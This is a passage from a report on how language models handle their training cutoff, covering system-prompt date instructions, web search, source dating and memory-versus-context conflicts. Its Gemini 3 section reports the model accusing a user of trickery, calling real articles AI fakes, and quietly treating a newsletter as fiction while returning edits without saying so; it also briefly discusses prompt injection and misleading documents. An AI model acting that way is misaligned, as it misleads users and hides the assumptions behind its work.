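Part of this difference comes from how people measure time. METR uses people who are new to a task, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for that would still leave a three- to fourfold difference. The slow growth is harder to interpret. OpenAI warns that its staff could have changed which tasks they give agents, and if they chose harder tasks as the agents improved, the success rate on tasks of a given length would rise less than the agents' ability.

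OpenAI's own figures still show a clear improvement. Between March and its November report, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. So AI may have improved quickly at real research work and still be much less reliable there than benchmark results suggest. A model that has only benchmark trends should not infer from them what AI can do in an office.

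### Forecasts that moved later

Forecasts of future milestones may not have moved earlier since the cutoff, even if AI has kept improving. In August 2025, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was that "weakly general AI" would arrive in April 2027. By July 2026, the median had moved to August 2028.

The expected wait had grown from 20 months to 25, even though 11 months had passed and the best index score had risen by about 12 points. Forecasters in 2025 had already expected progress, so they had reason to move their dates earlier only if it was faster than they expected. Metaculus also attaches fixed conditions to the question, and a delay in meeting one of them can push the date back while AI improves in other respects. The group of forecasters may also have changed. A long gap since a model's cutoff therefore makes higher test scores likely, but it doesn't indicate which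 way a forecast has moved.

There is also evidence that forecasters tend to expect too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with good forecasting records, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This doesn't conflict with the later date on Metaculus, which is for the arrival of general AI rather than for results on specific tests.

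Experts have underestimated AI progress before. *Language models surprised us* (Ajeya, 2023) describes a 2021 contest in which skilled forecasters predicted the best scores for June 2022 on two tests. On MMLU, which covers many academic and professional subjects, they expected 57% and the result was 68%. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, they expected about 13% and the result was 50%.

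The MATH result also shows that such changes can be too sudden for a smooth growth rate to predict. The best published score was about 7% until 29 June, the day before the forecasting deadline, when one paper raised it to 50%. On 28 June, the forecast would have looked too optimistic.

Forecasters don't always err in the same direction, however. AI experts surveyed in 2016 expected language abilities to arrive later than they did, but expected faster progress in game playing and robotics than actually occurred. In 2022, Jacob Steinhardt, who organized the 2021 contest, made new predictions for the following year that were fairly accurate. So it's reasonable to suspect that an old forecast of benchmark scores was too low, but not to add a fixed correction to every forecast.

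### Putting the estimate into an answer

An extrapolation usually supports a statement about direction and rough size. It doesn't support a specific score. For the FrontierMath question, "about 37%" would have been a bad answer even with the calculation behind it, because it sounds like a measurement and was wrong by 60 points. A better answer, invented here, is:

> The best score I know of on FrontierMath Tier 4 is about 5%, from July 2025. That was probably more than a year ago, and AI has been improving quickly at mathematics, so the best score is probably much higher now. The test may even be close to solved. Epoch AI's website should have the current figure.

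A model should date a low score in the same way when it uses one as evidence that AI can't do something.

Old results are better evidence of what AI can do than of what it can't. If the best system scored 90% on some test in August 2025, and nobody has changed or corrected the test, the best score a year later is still at least 90%.

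## Telling the model the date and recent events

An operator, meaning anyone who builds a product on a language model, can correct part of the model's outdated picture by adding text to the system prompt. The weights stay the same, so the change costs very little and takes effect in the next conversation. Five kinds of text help with questions about AI:

- Today's date replaces the model's own estimate.
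- The model's cutoff lets it work out how old its knowledge is.
- The names of newer models let it recognise them when a user mentions one, and use them in code.
- A few recent facts cover events that users are likely to ask about and that the model might otherwise deny.
- A rule for when to search identifies the questions that the model shouldn't answer from memory.

A system prompt has room for only a tiny part of a year's research, so the model will still be missing most of it.

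Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, including older versions, so readers can follow how one developer has handled each item. Willison noted in September 2026 that it doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork, its tools for longer tasks. According to the index page, *System prompts*, the company publishes only one version for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, so readers can't see what these models receive when search is on.

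### Anthropic's wording from July 2024 to November 2026

The earliest of these prompts, from 12 July 2024, is in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 3 系统提示* (2024), the Chinese edition of that model's page, which gives the prompt in English. The prompt states the current date and that the model's knowledge was last updated in August 2023, and instructs Claude to answer as "a highly informed individual in August 2023" might when talking to someone on the current date.

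Anthropic has kept that sentence almost unchanged for more than two years. Its instructions about later events have changed much more:

| Prompt | End of knowledge given | Instruction about later events |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3, July 2024 | August 2023 | None beyond the "informed individual" sentence |
| Claude Haiku 3.5, text chats, around late 2024 | July 2024 | Don't answer with certainty, and never call the events rumours or inaccurate |
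| Claude Haiku 4.5, October 2025 | January 2025 | Neither agree with nor deny claims about them, and suggest turning on search |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, autumn 2025 | January 2025 | Search without asking permission |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | June 2026 | Neither confirm nor deny claims that need a search to verify, and admit when a name or figure is unverified |
| Claude Opus 4.7, November 2026 | January 2026 | Neither confirm nor deny claims that need a search to verify |
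| Claude Opus 5, November 2026 | May 2026 | The same, with an exception for one event |

The Haiku and Sonnet prompts come from a page that Anthropic had online in October 2025. The last two are in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) and *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), from the Indonesian edition of the site.

The Haiku 3.5 rule would have prohibited ChatGPT's answer about Maduro, which attributed a true report to misinformation. The later rule against confirming or denying also prevents that mistake, but it can make a model too neutral about reports that are very probably true, such as the release of a successor to a year-old model. A better answer to those would be "I can't confirm that, but it's very likely."

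In October 2025, Anthropic told Haiku 4.5 that it "can't know either way" about events after January 2025. That was too strong, because the model's training data ran until July. In its 2026 prompts, Anthropic softened this to "often can't know", which allows for a model that has picked up some news from after its reliable cutoff.

The current date has become less prominent in the prompts. The older ones give it in a separate sentence. The November prompts for Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, and the one Anthropic published for Fable 5.1, give it only inside the "informed individual" sentence, as the date of the person Claude is talking to. Anthropic's software fills it in for each conversation. The model can still work out how old its knowledge is, but it has to take the current date from a comparison about an imaginary person. Stating both the current date and the cutoff date plainly seems safer.

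Anthropic has also tried to limit disclaimers. The Haiku 3.5 prompt allows at most one sentence of caveats per response and discourages mentioning both the cutoff and possible mistakes in the same reply. In the 2026 prompts, Anthropic tells Claude to mention its cutoff only when relevant, but also to point out wherever its knowledge "could be superseded" and direct the person to web search. These two instructions are compatible for most subjects, but almost any statement about the best AI systems could be superseded, so a model that follows the second instruction closely will add a disclaimer to nearly every answer about them.

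The Sonnet 4.5 prompt has the clearest published rule for searching. Anthropic told the model to search whenever someone asked about current news, and to take special care with yes-or-no events such as deaths, elections, appointments and major incidents. New AI models and benchmark records aren't on that list, although "current news" could cover both. Phukan and colleagues found with Opus 4.7 that even a broader rule doesn't guarantee a search.

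### The wrong cutoff in the prompt

Stating a cutoff date in the system prompt helps only if the date is right. The October 2025 page has two prompts for Claude Haiku 3.5. The one for text chats puts the end of the model's knowledge in July 2024, and the one for chats with images puts it at the start of December 2024. Both prompts describe the same model, so the dates can't both be right. Anthropic may have copied part of the second prompt from one for a newer model.

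Giving a model a cutoff date that is too late does more harm than giving one that is too early. For example, a model's training data may end in July while its prompt gives the cutoff as December. If a user mentions an AI release from October, the model may infer that the release would be in its training data and deny that it happened. If the date is too early, the model may express needless doubt about something its training data covers. When an operator finds two cutoff dates for a model, the earlier one is therefore usually safer for questions about the model's knowledge. The earlier date is worse for estimating today's date, but this doesn't matter if the operator supplies today's date.

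The prompt for chats with images also includes an unusual instruction to answer questions about events very close to the cutoff but mention that Claude's information may be limited. Anthropic's examples are the election of Donald Trump, the 2024 World Series and "events in AI that happened in late 2024". This is more useful than treating the cutoff as a sharp boundary, because training data has thin coverage of the last months before it.

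### Names of newer models

Anthropic's prompts list the company's most recent models, and the list changes quickly. This is how it looked in four prompts from 2026:

| Prompt | Fable | Opus | Sonnet | Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, launched in June | 5 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Fable 5.1, 1 September | 5.1 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Opus 5, 30 October | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Opus 5, 9 November | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

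Anthropic gave Fable 5 the first of these lists, and none of the four names on it was still current five months later. The last change came on the day Anthropic launched Fable 5.2. An operator who copies such a list into a prompt and doesn't update it will soon be giving the model outdated information with the authority of an instruction.

Older models can benefit most from being told about recent events. Opus 4.7's knowledge ends in January 2026, before any of the models on the November list came out. In Opus 4.7's prompt, Anthropic describes the model as part of an earlier generation, names the newer models, and gives the exact identifiers that programs use to call them. Opus 4.7 can then name the newest Claude and write code that uses it. The list has no test results, so Opus 4.7 still has no information about how well the newer models perform.

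The list also covers only Anthropic's products. If someone asks Opus 4.7, with search turned off, to compare the leading AI companies, it has the names of Anthropic's models from November but only those of competitors' models from January or earlier. The comparison could easily favour Anthropic for that reason alone. An operator who wants fair comparisons should list recent models from several companies or list none.

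An old model may receive little new information even when its prompt is updated. When Anthropic updated Opus 3's prompt on 29 May 2026, the model's knowledge was 33 months old. The update added one sentence, which explained that users can switch models during a conversation, so earlier messages that give a different model name or cutoff may be accurate. The update did not add any information about newer models.

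That sentence, which is also in the newer prompts, prevents confusion when a user switches models during a conversation. If a user asks Opus 4.7 for its cutoff and then switches to Opus 5, the conversation will contain "my knowledge ends in January 2026", apparently as Opus 5's own statement. Without an explanation, Opus 5 might repeat the date or apologise for an error that no model made.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

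The exception in the Opus 5 prompt concerns the suspension of two of Anthropic's own models. Anthropic says it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended access to both on 12 June to comply with export controls from the US Department of Commerce. The Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

Opus 5's training data ends in May, so it contains none of this. A user who asks why the government had Anthropic's best model taken offline three days after launch might sound confused, as might someone who asks about the capture of Maduro. Anthropic therefore added a notice with the dates and a link to the company's statement, and told Claude to confirm the events if anyone asks. The notice also tells Claude that this text is its only source on the events and that things may have changed since, so it should search for newer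 information if it can. Willison quoted the notice on 9 August as a way to keep Claude from giving incorrect answers about the controls.

It is a good example for other operators, because surprising events need a notice more than expected ones do. A model can infer that its developer has released something new, but it has to be told that a government stopped the release.

The November prompt for Opus 4.7 doesn't include this notice, although the model's knowledge ends four months earlier. With search off, its instructions would lead it to neither confirm nor deny the suspension, so two models from the same company may answer the same question differently on the same day.

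Operators may also need to add facts from before the cutoff. Both prompts from autumn 2025 included the result of the November 2024 US presidential election and the date of the inauguration, even though they said the models' reliable knowledge ended at the end of January 2025. Anthropic presumably included these facts because most of the training text about US politics still described Joe Biden as president. Operators may need to add AI results from the last few months of a model's training data for the same reason, since most of the text still describes the earlier record.

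Text added to a prompt becomes outdated too. Another passage in the Opus 5 prompt explains why Opus 5 answers some questions sent to Fable, and calls this arrangement "very recent". The passage was still there on 9 November, five months after Fable 5 introduced the arrangement. It quotes an Anthropic blog post that calls Opus 5 the company's "next-most-capable model" after Fable. In a July copy of Anthropic's launch post, the same sentence names Opus 4.8. Anthropic may have updated the post later or changed the quotation in the prompt. By November, Opus 5.5 had been out for weeks, so the description probably no longer fitted Opus 5 either.

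Putting a date next to each added fact would help with this. "As of 9 November 2026, the newest Opus model is Opus 5.5" stays true even after a newer one is released, and a model that is also given today's date can judge how likely the information is to be out of date.

### Supplying the date through the API

Developers usually build products on a model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Anthropic notes that its updates to the app prompts do not apply to the Claude API. The same model may therefore give a good answer about recent models in the Claude app but an outdated one in another company's product.

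The developer has to supply the date and any recent facts. A program should insert the date automatically, because a date typed into the prompt by hand will be wrong the next day. In Python, this is enough:

```python
from datetime import date

system_prompt = (
    f"Today's date is {date.today().isoformat()}. "
    "Your training data ends in January 2026."
)
```

The program should rebuild this text for each conversation. If it builds the text only when the server starts, the date will be as old as the last restart.

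People who use a chatbot without access to its system prompt can put the same information in their first message. Many apps also let users save instructions that apply to every conversation. A sentence such as "Newer AI models than the ones you know of probably exist" belongs there because it won't become outdated, as a fixed date would.

### Three sample instructions

The following instructions are invented examples for a model whose training data ends in January 2026. The faults are predicted from the errors described so far, and a particular model may avoid them.

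| Instruction | Likely fault | Example of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| "Today is 1 December 2026." | The model puts the new date on old information | "As of December 2026, the best AI model is Claude Opus 4.5." |
| "Today is 1 December 2026. Your training data ends in January 2026." | The model adds the cutoff to answers that don't need it | "As of my January 2026 cutoff, a neural network consists of layers." |
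| The same, plus "Assume that newer AI models and results exist." | The model distrusts facts that can't have changed, or accepts any claim about a new model | "GPT-5's launch score has probably changed since then." |

The first fault is the most harmful. Without a date, a reader may wonder how old the answer is, but "as of December 2026" makes the answer look as if it has been checked. The model could avoid this by comparing the date with its estimate of its cutoff, but that estimate is often wrong. A date in the prompt may also change the year a model states without changing much else.

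With the second instruction, the model can calculate that its knowledge is ten months old. It still has to infer that ten months is a long time in AI, and some models will instead say only "I can't know what has happened since", which is true but doesn't help the user.

The third instruction supplies the missing inference. Its assumption is also safe for almost any model in public use, because new AI systems come out every few weeks. The instruction causes errors when a model applies it too widely. GPT-5's score at launch is a historical fact, even if other models have since beaten it. And the likely existence of newer models doesn't mean that every model a user names is real. If someone asks about "Claude Opus 9", the model should say it doesn't know of a model by that name and offer to check.

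A longer instruction can limit these faults:

> Today is 1 December 2026. Your training data ends in January 2026. Better results and newer AI models have come out since then, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 (list checked on 1 December 2026). If an answer depends on what AI can do now, search before answering. If you can't search, give the latest result you know with its date, and say that it has probably been beaten. Don't invent names or scores for newer models. Don't mention your cutoff when the answer can't have changed.

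The phrase "depends on what AI can do now" is meant to cover requests such as staffing plans, which don't mention recent AI. The last sentence is meant to prevent needless disclaimers, which take up space and lead readers to skip the warnings that matter.

### Changing the model itself

A developer can also change the weights so that the model does better even when nobody supplies a prompt. Most operators can't do this with a closed model, or can do it only through a limited fine-tuning service.

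Continued training on recent text is the only one of these methods that could give a model broad new knowledge, but it can also damage older knowledge, and the developer has to test the model again. Suppose a developer updates a model every three months and needs two months to train and test each update. The model's knowledge would be two months old at each release and five months old just before the next, or 3.5 months on average. With yearly updates and five months of preparation, the average would be 11 months. The faster schedule would be a large improvement, but several new AI systems can come out within 3.5 months, so even a frequently updated model would need the date and a search tool.

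Editing single facts takes fewer resources. A developer could change the weights so that the model completes "The newest Claude model is" with "Fable 5.2". But the edit may not change related answers, such as which model to use in code or what AI agents can do. Similarly, the edits by van Adrichem and colleagues changed the year a model stated but had little effect on its verb tenses. The edit would also be wrong as soon as Anthropic released another model. A line in the system prompt can supply the same fact, and anyone can read and correct it.

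The third option is to train the model on documents about its situation. These could explain that developers usually release a model several months after its training data ends, and that people then use it for a year or more. The documents wouldn't tell the model about recent events, but they would address its assumption that no time has passed since its training data ended. This training would also work when people use the model through the API without a system prompt. The documents wouldn't become outdated, provided they describe the gap in general terms and don't name a current year.

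General statements about the cutoff may not be enough, because a model could learn to explain its cutoff perfectly when asked and still recommend an old system in the middle of a programming task. The training material should also include examples of the desired behaviour, such as a business plan that allows for better AI than the training data describes, or a code review that leaves an unfamiliar model name unchanged. Other examples should show cases where the right answer has no disclaimer, and cases where the prompt gives an unexpected date and the model accepts it.

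Developers can also update the old conversations they reuse in post-training. Otherwise, the model may learn from them the same assumption that the new documents are meant to remove. Zhao and colleagues' findings with Llama 2 suggest that updating these conversations could lead a model to give the newest AI results it has learned instead of older ones.

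## Searching for the current state and accepting what is found

A system prompt has room for only a few recent facts, so a model that answers questions about current AI also needs to search the web. It has to identify questions that need a search, write a query that brings up recent pages, estimate how old their information is, reconcile it with what it learned in training, and give the date of the evidence in its answer. A model that does most of this well can still fail by rejecting what it finds. Google's Gemini 3, for example, sometimes treated current information in its context as fake.

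### Deciding to search

A model should search whenever the answer could have changed since its cutoff. Most models do so when a question is plainly about the present. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) cites an experiment by Kale in which four models searched on 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions that required it. Phukan and colleagues found that models search less reliably when a request depends on a recent change without mentioning it.

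Sometimes the model has no search tool. In *Gemini lives in 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Spaceaveiro describes setting the correct date for Gemini in AI Studio, Google's site for developers, and still getting no information about recent events. Someone suggested switching on the "Grounding with Google Search" setting. The AI Downside's *Gemini Often Won't Search the Web* (2026) claims more broadly that Google's software often withholds the search tool in ordinary use without telling the user. The blog is anonymous and relies partly on a leaked system prompt, so the claim needs better evidence.

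Links in an answer don't prove that the model searched. In another forum thread, *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reports that Gemini offered to add references to a website. Every link it added led to an error page, while the Gemini app gave the same user several working, current links. Opening one or two links takes a few seconds and catches invented ones.

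### Old names in the query

A model that searches with the names it remembers will mostly find pages about those names. Walters and colleagues give an example with GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models. They told it the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Luna ran one search, which included Chriss's name and was limited to PayPal's website. It got 18 results, opened none, and answered that Chriss was still chief executive, linking to an outdated article on the company's site.

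The name came from the question in that case, but a model can also supply an old name itself. These invented examples are for a model whose training data ends in January 2026 and that receives the question in December:

| Question | Query built from memory | Likely results | Better query |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the best AI model? | "Claude Opus 4.5 vs GPT-5.2" | Comparisons from the previous winter | "AI model rankings December 2026" |
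| How good is AI at programming? | "Claude Opus 4.5 coding benchmark" | Scores of one old model | "coding benchmark leaderboard December 2026" |
| What does OpenAI's best model cost? | "GPT-5.2 API price" | The price of GPT-5.2 | "OpenAI API pricing" |

The queries in the last column describe what the user wants to know without specifying names. Answering the question may take more than one search. The first can identify the current models, and the second can look up their scores or prices by name. A search may also need to identify the current benchmarks first, because developers may have moved to a harder test than the one in the model's training data.

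The date in a query matters too, as Claude Sonnet 4's searches for "2024" showed. Tabbit, a third-party site, reproduces a Google prompt template with an instruction for Gemini 3 Flash to follow the supplied date when writing queries. Late in the year, the year alone is still vague, since "2026" also matches pages from January. A date in the query also doesn't help to find pages that are updated at the same address, such as a developer's price list.

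### Reading beyond the search results

Search engines show a short extract, or snippet, under each link. Models often answer from the snippets alone. This is faster and cheaper than opening the pages, but the model misses most of the text, including any signs that a page is old.

Walters and colleagues measured how often this leads to outdated answers. They collected 225 facts from sports, finance, medicine and other fields, all of which had changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff reported for any model in the study. They first tested Luna with OpenAI's own search. Then they tested Luna and six configurations of open models with ten saved search results for each fact, which always included a page with the right answer.

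Luna got 23% of the open questions right without search, and about 93% of those it answered when it had OpenAI's search. But it opened no page in 54% of the cases where it used that search. With the saved results, answers based only on snippets were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when a model opened a page and cited it. For the open models on sports, the figures were 20.2% and 2.1%.

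Some of that difference may come from the mix of models, because Qwen3-8B was the least accurate and also the most likely to open no page. A second experiment gives better evidence that reading the page helps. Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about sports when it had to find the right page itself, and it opened no page in any of those 14 cases. When Walters and colleagues put the same page in the prompt, it accepted none. Qwen3-8B improved less, from 16 of 49 to 8, so a weaker model can still give the old answer even with the page in its prompt.

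Readers can often catch an outdated answer by opening the page it cites. When the models had to name a source, the cited page contradicted 27 of 33 outdated answers and 6 of 694 up-to-date ones.

### Judging the dates and sources

A page's publication date may be much later than the facts in it. An article from December can repeat a benchmark score from March, and a site can put a new date on an old article to attract readers. To judge whether an AI result is current, a reader needs to know when the test took place and which models were available then.

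The newest page isn't always the right one either. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes pages that are recent and accurate but answer a slightly different question. In one example, a 2026 page names Taylor Swift as the artist with the most Album of the Year wins, but the question isn't limited to artists. Similarly, yesterday's article on the best open model doesn't show which model is best overall.

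To find the step at which models fail, Hu and colleagues had 13 models answer 144 questions about fast-changing facts, taken from three existing tests, with and without search. With search, GPT-5.4 improved from 48.6% to 70.1%, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 26.4% to 49.3%. These scores are low for models with search, but many of the questions come from a test whose makers revised each question until leading models consistently failed it.

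When a model answered incorrectly, the team checked whether the search had found the necessary evidence. They also asked the question again, giving the model only that evidence. If it then answered correctly, they added the other documents back. If it failed again, it could evidently use the evidence, but the other documents misled it. For the two best systems, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, this kind of distraction was the main problem, and poor searches mattered less.

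The models relied heavily on dates and web addresses when they chose between documents. Accuracy fell by 7.3 percentage points when Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of correct and outdated documents, and by 23.6 points when they swapped the web addresses of correct and false ones. Trusting a date or a familiar address is often reasonable, but it leads to errors when the date or address is wrong.

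Even the researchers' answer key went out of date. Of the errors they found in it, 76% were answers that had been correct until the facts changed.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 the day before its release on 18 November 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). In his account, reproduced in the review *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, he told Gemini that it was 2025, and the model rejected the date and accused him of tricking it.

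Karpathy then showed it articles and images from 2025. Gemini called them fakes that he had made with generative AI. It argued that real Wikipedia entries were AI-generated, listed the "dead giveaways", and cited small details in Google Image thumbnails as further proof. Karpathy eventually noticed that he had left the search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model searched and found that he was right. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model apologised.

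Gemini had some reason to doubt the images. A user who can fake one screenshot can fake ten, so further screenshots add little once the first has raised suspicion. Search results were better evidence because Karpathy didn't control them. Gemini's larger error was that it treated an elaborate deception as more likely than the passing of a year, although it must have been in use after its training data ended.

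Karpathy suspected that he had an early version with an outdated system prompt, so the setup may have been at fault. That can't explain a second case in the same review, where the system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about recent events in AI, asked Gemini 3 to edit her work. In its reasoning, the model treated that date as the future, the newsletter as fiction and GPT-5 as an invented model. It then returned ordinary editing suggestions without mentioning any of this.

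That silence could affect the work, because an editor who takes an article for fiction will check that the story is consistent but has no reason to check whether a benchmark score is right.

An earlier model reacted to evidence just as oddly. In the thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user describes sharing a security camera picture, to which the model replied that the year on the picture was wrong. The user played along, and the model eventually accepted that it was April 2024 and that the user was sending it information from 2025.

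### Search results taken for speculation

Turning on search did not always solve the problem. In February 2026, a post on the forum LessWrong quoted Gemini 3's reasoning on several questions about current events, including "Which LLMs are at the frontier?" The search results named GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, both of which existed. Gemini's reasoning described both models as speculative, treated the pages as hypothetical scenarios, and began to consider how such fictional models might influence the user's expectations about AI.

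When asked who led the US Department of War, the model took news reports from 2026 for satire or an alternate reality because they mentioned a second Trump term. It then correctly named Pete Hegseth. When asked to list the year's most surprising events so far, it considered whether the user wanted predictions, whether the computer's clock was wrong and whether it was being tested.

The author found that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but only after spending a lot of time and computation on these theories. Someone who read only the answers might not have noticed anything wrong. The risk is greater in longer tasks, where the model may quietly leave out a result it has classified as fiction.

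It isn't clear why Gemini did this. Blair speculates that Google trained it on so many tests that it came to treat unusual inputs as signs of another test. A commenter on LessWrong suggested that the behavior is a side effect of training against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of a model. Both explanations are plausible, and both could be true.

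A model has little reason to answer differently even if the date and search results might be part of a test. The answer they support is correct if they are real, and it is also the expected answer if they belong to a test whose scenario is set in February 2026.

Reports of later behaviour are mixed. In January 2026, Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, gave 2028 as the year after 2026, according to Futurism's *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (2026). ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also got the question wrong at first and then corrected themselves. Gemini 3 answered it correctly, but its reasoning a month later still treated 2026 as hypothetical. In September, Gemini got four of five recent events right in the Tom's Guide test. This may mean Google has fixed the problem, but right answers alone can't prove it, because Gemini 3 also gave mostly right answers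 while its reasoning treated the date as doubtful.

### How much to believe a surprising report

A model shouldn't accept everything it finds, because web pages contain mistakes, hoaxes and prompt injections that could mislead it. But recent true reports also look improbable to a model with old training data. If it rejects whatever surprises it, it will reject much of the recent news about AI.

The model can deal with both problems by using Bayes' rule, the odds calculation from the Maduro example. It multiplies the odds of a claim by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

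As an illustration, suppose a model finds a news report about an AI system it doesn't know, and that such a report is 20 times as likely if the system exists as if it doesn't. If the model assumes that hardly any time has passed since its cutoff, it may start by giving the system a 1% chance of existing. The report raises the odds from 1:99 to 20:99, which is a probability of 17%, so the model would still call the system fictional.

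If the starting probability is 20%, the same report, given the same weight, raises the odds from 1:4 to 20:4, a probability of 83%.

The 20% can come from allowing for the gap. Say there is a 95% chance that at least a year has passed since the cutoff, and that the system would have a 21% chance of existing in that case, compared with 1% if almost no time has passed:

0.95 × 21% + 0.05 × 1% = 20%

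This correction applies only to claims that become more likely as time passes. After a year, a new model from OpenAI is close to certain and a new record on a benchmark is likely. A report that an AI system has cured all cancers should still start with a very low probability.

Allowing for the gap also makes a hoax about a new model more believable, since a fake news report would reach 83% too, so the model reading it still has to check the source. The next table shows how much the source matters, again with invented ratios.

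| Evidence | How many times likelier if the claim is true | Result from 1% | Result from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An anonymous post | 3 | 3% | 43% |
| A news report | 20 | 17% | 83% |
| The developer's own model page | 200 | 67% | 98% |

If the initial probability that a model exists is 20%, an anonymous post about it is a reason to keep looking. The developer's page is enough to settle whether the model exists, but not how good it is, because developers choose which results to show.

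A second news report would raise the probability from 83% to 99% if it were independent of the first. But many reports about AI repeat the same press release, and a second report of that kind adds almost no evidence, so it's better to read the original announcement than to count headlines.

Bayes' rule also explains why Gemini could read accurate search results and keep doubting. If a model assumes that a simulation would produce the same results as the real web, the likelihood ratio is 1, and no search can change the probability it assigns to being in a simulation.

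### Conflicts between memory and retrieved text

Models sometimes trust the text they are given too little and sometimes too much. As evidence of too little trust, *Task Matters* (2025) reports that models did worse when a task required an answer that contradicted their memory, except in tasks that needed no knowledge. The less plausible the text was, the more they relied on memory. This is sensible when the text is nonsense, but what seems plausible to a model depends on its training data, so it could also discount a true report of a large advance in AI.

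*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found that the more changeable a fact was, the harder it was to persuade a model with text in the prompt. Changeability predicted this better than the fact's popularity did. The opposite would be better, since changeable facts most need updating. If the pattern holds for AI research, models will be hard to correct on a subject where their memory is especially likely to be wrong.

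Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns of a similar problem in Google's own model, which may go back to its training data if a prompt contradicts real-world facts, such as by claiming that crabs are fictional. The guide suggests telling the model to treat the supplied text as the only source of truth. This can work for a document the user trusts, but with web search it would make the model accept false pages too. A better instruction for search would be: "A page may describe events after your training data ends. An unfamiliar model name or a recent date is not a sign that it is fake. Check who published it."

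At least as much evidence shows models trusting documents too much. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested models with pairs of documents based on official recommendations, one current and one superseded. The models followed the current document almost every time. But the outdated one often led a model to get a question wrong that it had answered correctly without any document, and telling the model to follow the document made this worse.

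Hu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini with several kinds of misleading documents. The prompt always contained the correct evidence too. The last column gives the results after a model removed the documents it judged irrelevant or unreliable.

| Documents in the prompt | Correct answers | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Correct evidence only | 70.8% | – |
| With outdated pages | 64.6% | 62.5% |
| With outdated pages and pages that answer a different question | 55.6% | 52.8% |
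| The same, plus old pages with new dates and invented claims | 43.1% | 57.6% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 43.1% |

Outdated pages alone lowered accuracy modestly, because the model could usually pick the newest document. False documents lowered it far more. The test was harsher than most real searches, since Hu and colleagues wrote or altered many of the documents to mislead, but it shows that a developer can't fix Gemini's suspicion by training it to believe everything. Filtering raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy on false pages and slightly lowered it otherwise. With GLM-4.7-Flash, a smaller open model, filtering cut accuracy on false pages from 34.8% to 19.8%, so filtering depends on the model's ability to judge sources well.

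A model can also store both an outdated and a newer version of a fact. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found that four open models gave an outdated answer to some questions even though other prompts could draw out the newer one. Putting a date before the question recovered the newer answer in 61% to 81% of those cases. So a model may need the date even for events that its training data covers.

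Walters and colleagues examined the layers of three open models to see how the models come to give an outdated answer when the prompt also contains the current one. The researchers used football transfers, such as Anthony Gordon's move from Newcastle United to Barcelona. The prompt contained a false statement that he still played for Newcastle, followed by his current Wikipedia page. The researchers then converted the numbers in each layer into scores for the two clubs.

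When Qwen3-8B got such a question right, the new club took the lead in the upper layers and kept it. When it got one wrong, the new club led for a while before the old one overtook it in the final layers, so the page had influenced the computation but not enough to change the answer. When Gemma 4 31B failed, the old club led from the start. These measurements show where the answers diverge but not why. The prompt also contained a false statement, so the test differs from a plain conflict between memory and a page.

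### Has any AI solved ARC-AGI-3?

Suppose somebody asks this question on 15 September 2026, and the model's training data ends in January, two months before the full test came out.

A model should search before answering "no," because the answer can change to "yes" at any time. It should also leave model names out of its query. "GPT-5.2 ARC-AGI-3" would return old results at best, while "ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard September 2026" can return systems that aren't in the model's training data.

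The answer now depends on how far the model reads. These drafts are invented, but the scores are real:

| Evidence used | Draft answer |
|---|---|
| Memory only | "Not that I know of. The full test hadn't come out when my training data ended." |
| An article from March | "No, the best AI systems score below 1%." |
| A headline from September | "Yes, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%." |
| The scores and test conditions from ARC Prize, which runs the test | "Not on the score that compares models under the same conditions, which is 62.7%." |

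The March article was accurate when it appeared, but it is too old to answer the question. The September headline is recent and fits OpenAI's claim that Astra saturates the test. However, the 99.9% score comes from a harness that rival developers couldn't use, not from ARC Prize's Standard harness. The scores from both harnesses appeared at the same time, so choosing the newest page wouldn't have helped decide between them.

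The model then has to reconcile this with its memory. A rise from below 1% to 62.7% in six months may look like a mistake, and GPT-6 Astra is a name it has never seen. Eight months after its cutoff, though, a new OpenAI model is to be expected, and ARC Prize has no obvious reason to exaggerate a developer's score on its own test. The model can accept the result and write:

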